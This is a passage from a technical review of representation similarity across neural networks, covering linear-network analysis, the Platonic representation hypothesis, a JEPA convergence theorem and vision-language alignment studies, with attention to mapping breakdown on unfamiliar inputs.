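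A mapping can also break down between hidden layers without any difference in behaviour. Braun and colleagues derive a formula for every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network. It leaves the hidden layer almost free to respond in any way to directions that never vary in the training data. Suppose, for example, that inputs have two components, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that $x_2$ is always zero in training, and that the task is to return $x_1$. Three networks solve it perfectly:

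| Network | Hidden representation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(x_1,\ 0)$ | $x_1$ |
| B | $(x_1,\ x_2)$ | $x_1$ |
| C | $(x_1,\ x_2)$ | $x_1 + x_2$ |

A and B give the same output for every input, but once $x_2$ varies, no mapping exists from A's hidden layer to B's. B and C always have identical hidden representations, but their outputs differ whenever $x_2$ isn't zero. A hidden-layer mapping can therefore fail between networks that behave the same and succeed between networks that behave differently. To find out whether a breakdown affects behaviour, a researcher has to check what the later layers do with the information the mapping loses.

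Braun and colleagues also asked which requirements force networks to share a representation. In their analysis, robustness to noise in the weights does so by restricting the representation to one that reflects the task, and their simulations of nonlinear networks showed the same pattern. Robustness to noisy inputs and low error on new data do not force networks to share a representation. Similar representations may therefore reflect a shared need for robustness to weight noise, rather than equal performance alone.

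### Shared structure in large models

Huh and colleagues based the Platonic representation hypothesis on the observation that models that do better on standard tasks have more similar representations. The trend was clear when similarity was measured by nearest neighbours but, as Bangachev and colleagues point out, very weak when it was measured by CKA.

Huh and colleagues' explanation starts from an idealised network that learns which things occur together. In the best solution, the inner product of two representations is

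$$f(x_1)\cdot f(x_2) = \log\frac{P(x_1,x_2)}{P(x_1)\,P(x_2)} + C,$$

where $P(x_1,x_2)$ is the probability that $x_1$ and $x_2$ occur together and $C$ is a constant. Networks that observe the same world should therefore end up with the same inner products. Bangachev and colleagues object that these probabilities may differ between datasets and between pictures and text. They also doubt that representations with a few thousand numbers can reproduce so large a table of values. For studying breakdown there is a further gap, since training data give no estimate for things that never occur in them.

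*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves convergence for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a family of training methods. A JEPA trains an encoder on *positive pairs*, which are pairs of inputs that should receive similar vectors. An extra term in the loss prevents the encoder from giving every input the same vector.

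The theorem treats the world as a finite set of states $z$, each with a nonzero probability. A function $g_1$ turns each state into a picture and $g_2$ turns it into a caption, without losing any information about the state. Suppose that the positive pairs for both encoders link the same states equally often, and that the best solution is unique up to rotation or reflection. The trained encoders $f_1$ and $f_2$ then satisfy

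$$f_1(g_1(z)) = Q\, f_2(g_2(z)) \quad \text{for every state } z,$$

where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix. The proof is short. Rewriting each loss in terms of states instead of pictures or captions turns both training problems into the same problem, so they have the same solutions.

Under these conditions, a few matched pairs determine the mapping $Q$, as long as their vectors span the whole space, and $Q$ then works for every other state in that world. The theorem doesn't cover a truly unfamiliar input, because such an input lies outside the set of states.

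The condition on positive pairs is hard to meet. Two crops of one photograph share its lighting and camera angle, which can differ between separate photographs of the same scene. An encoder trained on crops may use some of its dimensions for these details. Captions don't determine the details, so no rotation can match those dimensions. According to Balestriero and LeCun, next-token prediction has a similar problem because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation.

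When the pairs differ between the two encoders, the theorem has a weaker version. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be normalised tables of how often the positive pairs link each two states, and let $k$ be the number of dimensions of each encoder's vectors. For one form of the training objective, the root-mean-square distance between the encoders' vectors, after the best rotation, is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{\delta}\,\|K_1 - K_2\|_F,$$

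where $\delta$ is the gap between the $k$-th and next eigenvalues of $K_2$. This limits an average weighted by how often each state occurs. An average error of 0.1 could still include an error of 10 on a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

In their experiments, a text encoder with 109 million parameters learned from the texts of 940 million web images. Its neighbour overlap with the vision network DINOv2 was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. This is good evidence that the choice of training pairs matters. But the overlap is far from the exact match in the theorem, since on average the two networks shared fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours. The pair also didn't meet the theorem's condition, because DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs.

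The attributes-plus-noise model of Bangachev and colleagues allows a looser kind of shared structure. Written out in full, it is

$$f(x) = A\,\big(z(x) \odot m(x)\big) + \eta(x),$$

where $z(x)$ is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes the input has, $m(x)$ gives each attribute's strength, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The columns of $A$ are the directions that the network uses for the attributes, and $\eta(x)$ is error. Only $z(x)$ is the same in every network. Inputs with many attributes in common are close together in all of them, so the networks can agree about neighbours even when the distances differ. A single affine mapping could still fail, because the strengths may vary differently from input to input.

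To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a few active features from a long list. Across 30 representations of captioned photographs, the sparse features usually had more neighbours in common than the original representations did, especially between pictures and text. This supports the idea that the representations share attributes on ordinary photographs. None of their experiments, including the one with rare words, tested inputs far from the training data.

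*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared vision and language models layer by layer. On captioned pictures from Wikipedia, layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B matched best, with a neighbour overlap of 0.143. Two vision networks reached 0.538 on the same pictures, and two language models about 0.5. Final layers never gave the best match, so judging by a failed mapping between them can underestimate what two networks share.

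The captions also affected the result. With cleaner and more informative captions, the overlap between vision and language models rose above 0.3, higher than the overlap between CLIP's two encoders, which were trained together. Language models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge also matched the vision network better when the captions were detailed, with a correlation of 0.66. With short machine-written captions, the correlation was 0.26 and could have been due to chance. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning were not significantly related to the match, even with the detailed captions.

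All of these comparisons used ordinary captioned images, so they don't show whether the agreement extends to inputs far from training. Even the concepts that Gideoni and colleagues removed were missing only from the adapter's paired data.

Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement between vision and language, though the language models' representations had 1,536 to 5,120. They suggest that the remaining, weaker directions mostly contain noise or details specific to pictures or text. A mapping restricted to those 100 dimensions might work well on familiar inputs. But in Friedman and colleagues' experiments, weak directions that barely mattered on familiar bracket patterns became important on unfamiliar ones. Removing weak directions before fitting a mapping could therefore cause a breakdown that the full representations would have avoided.
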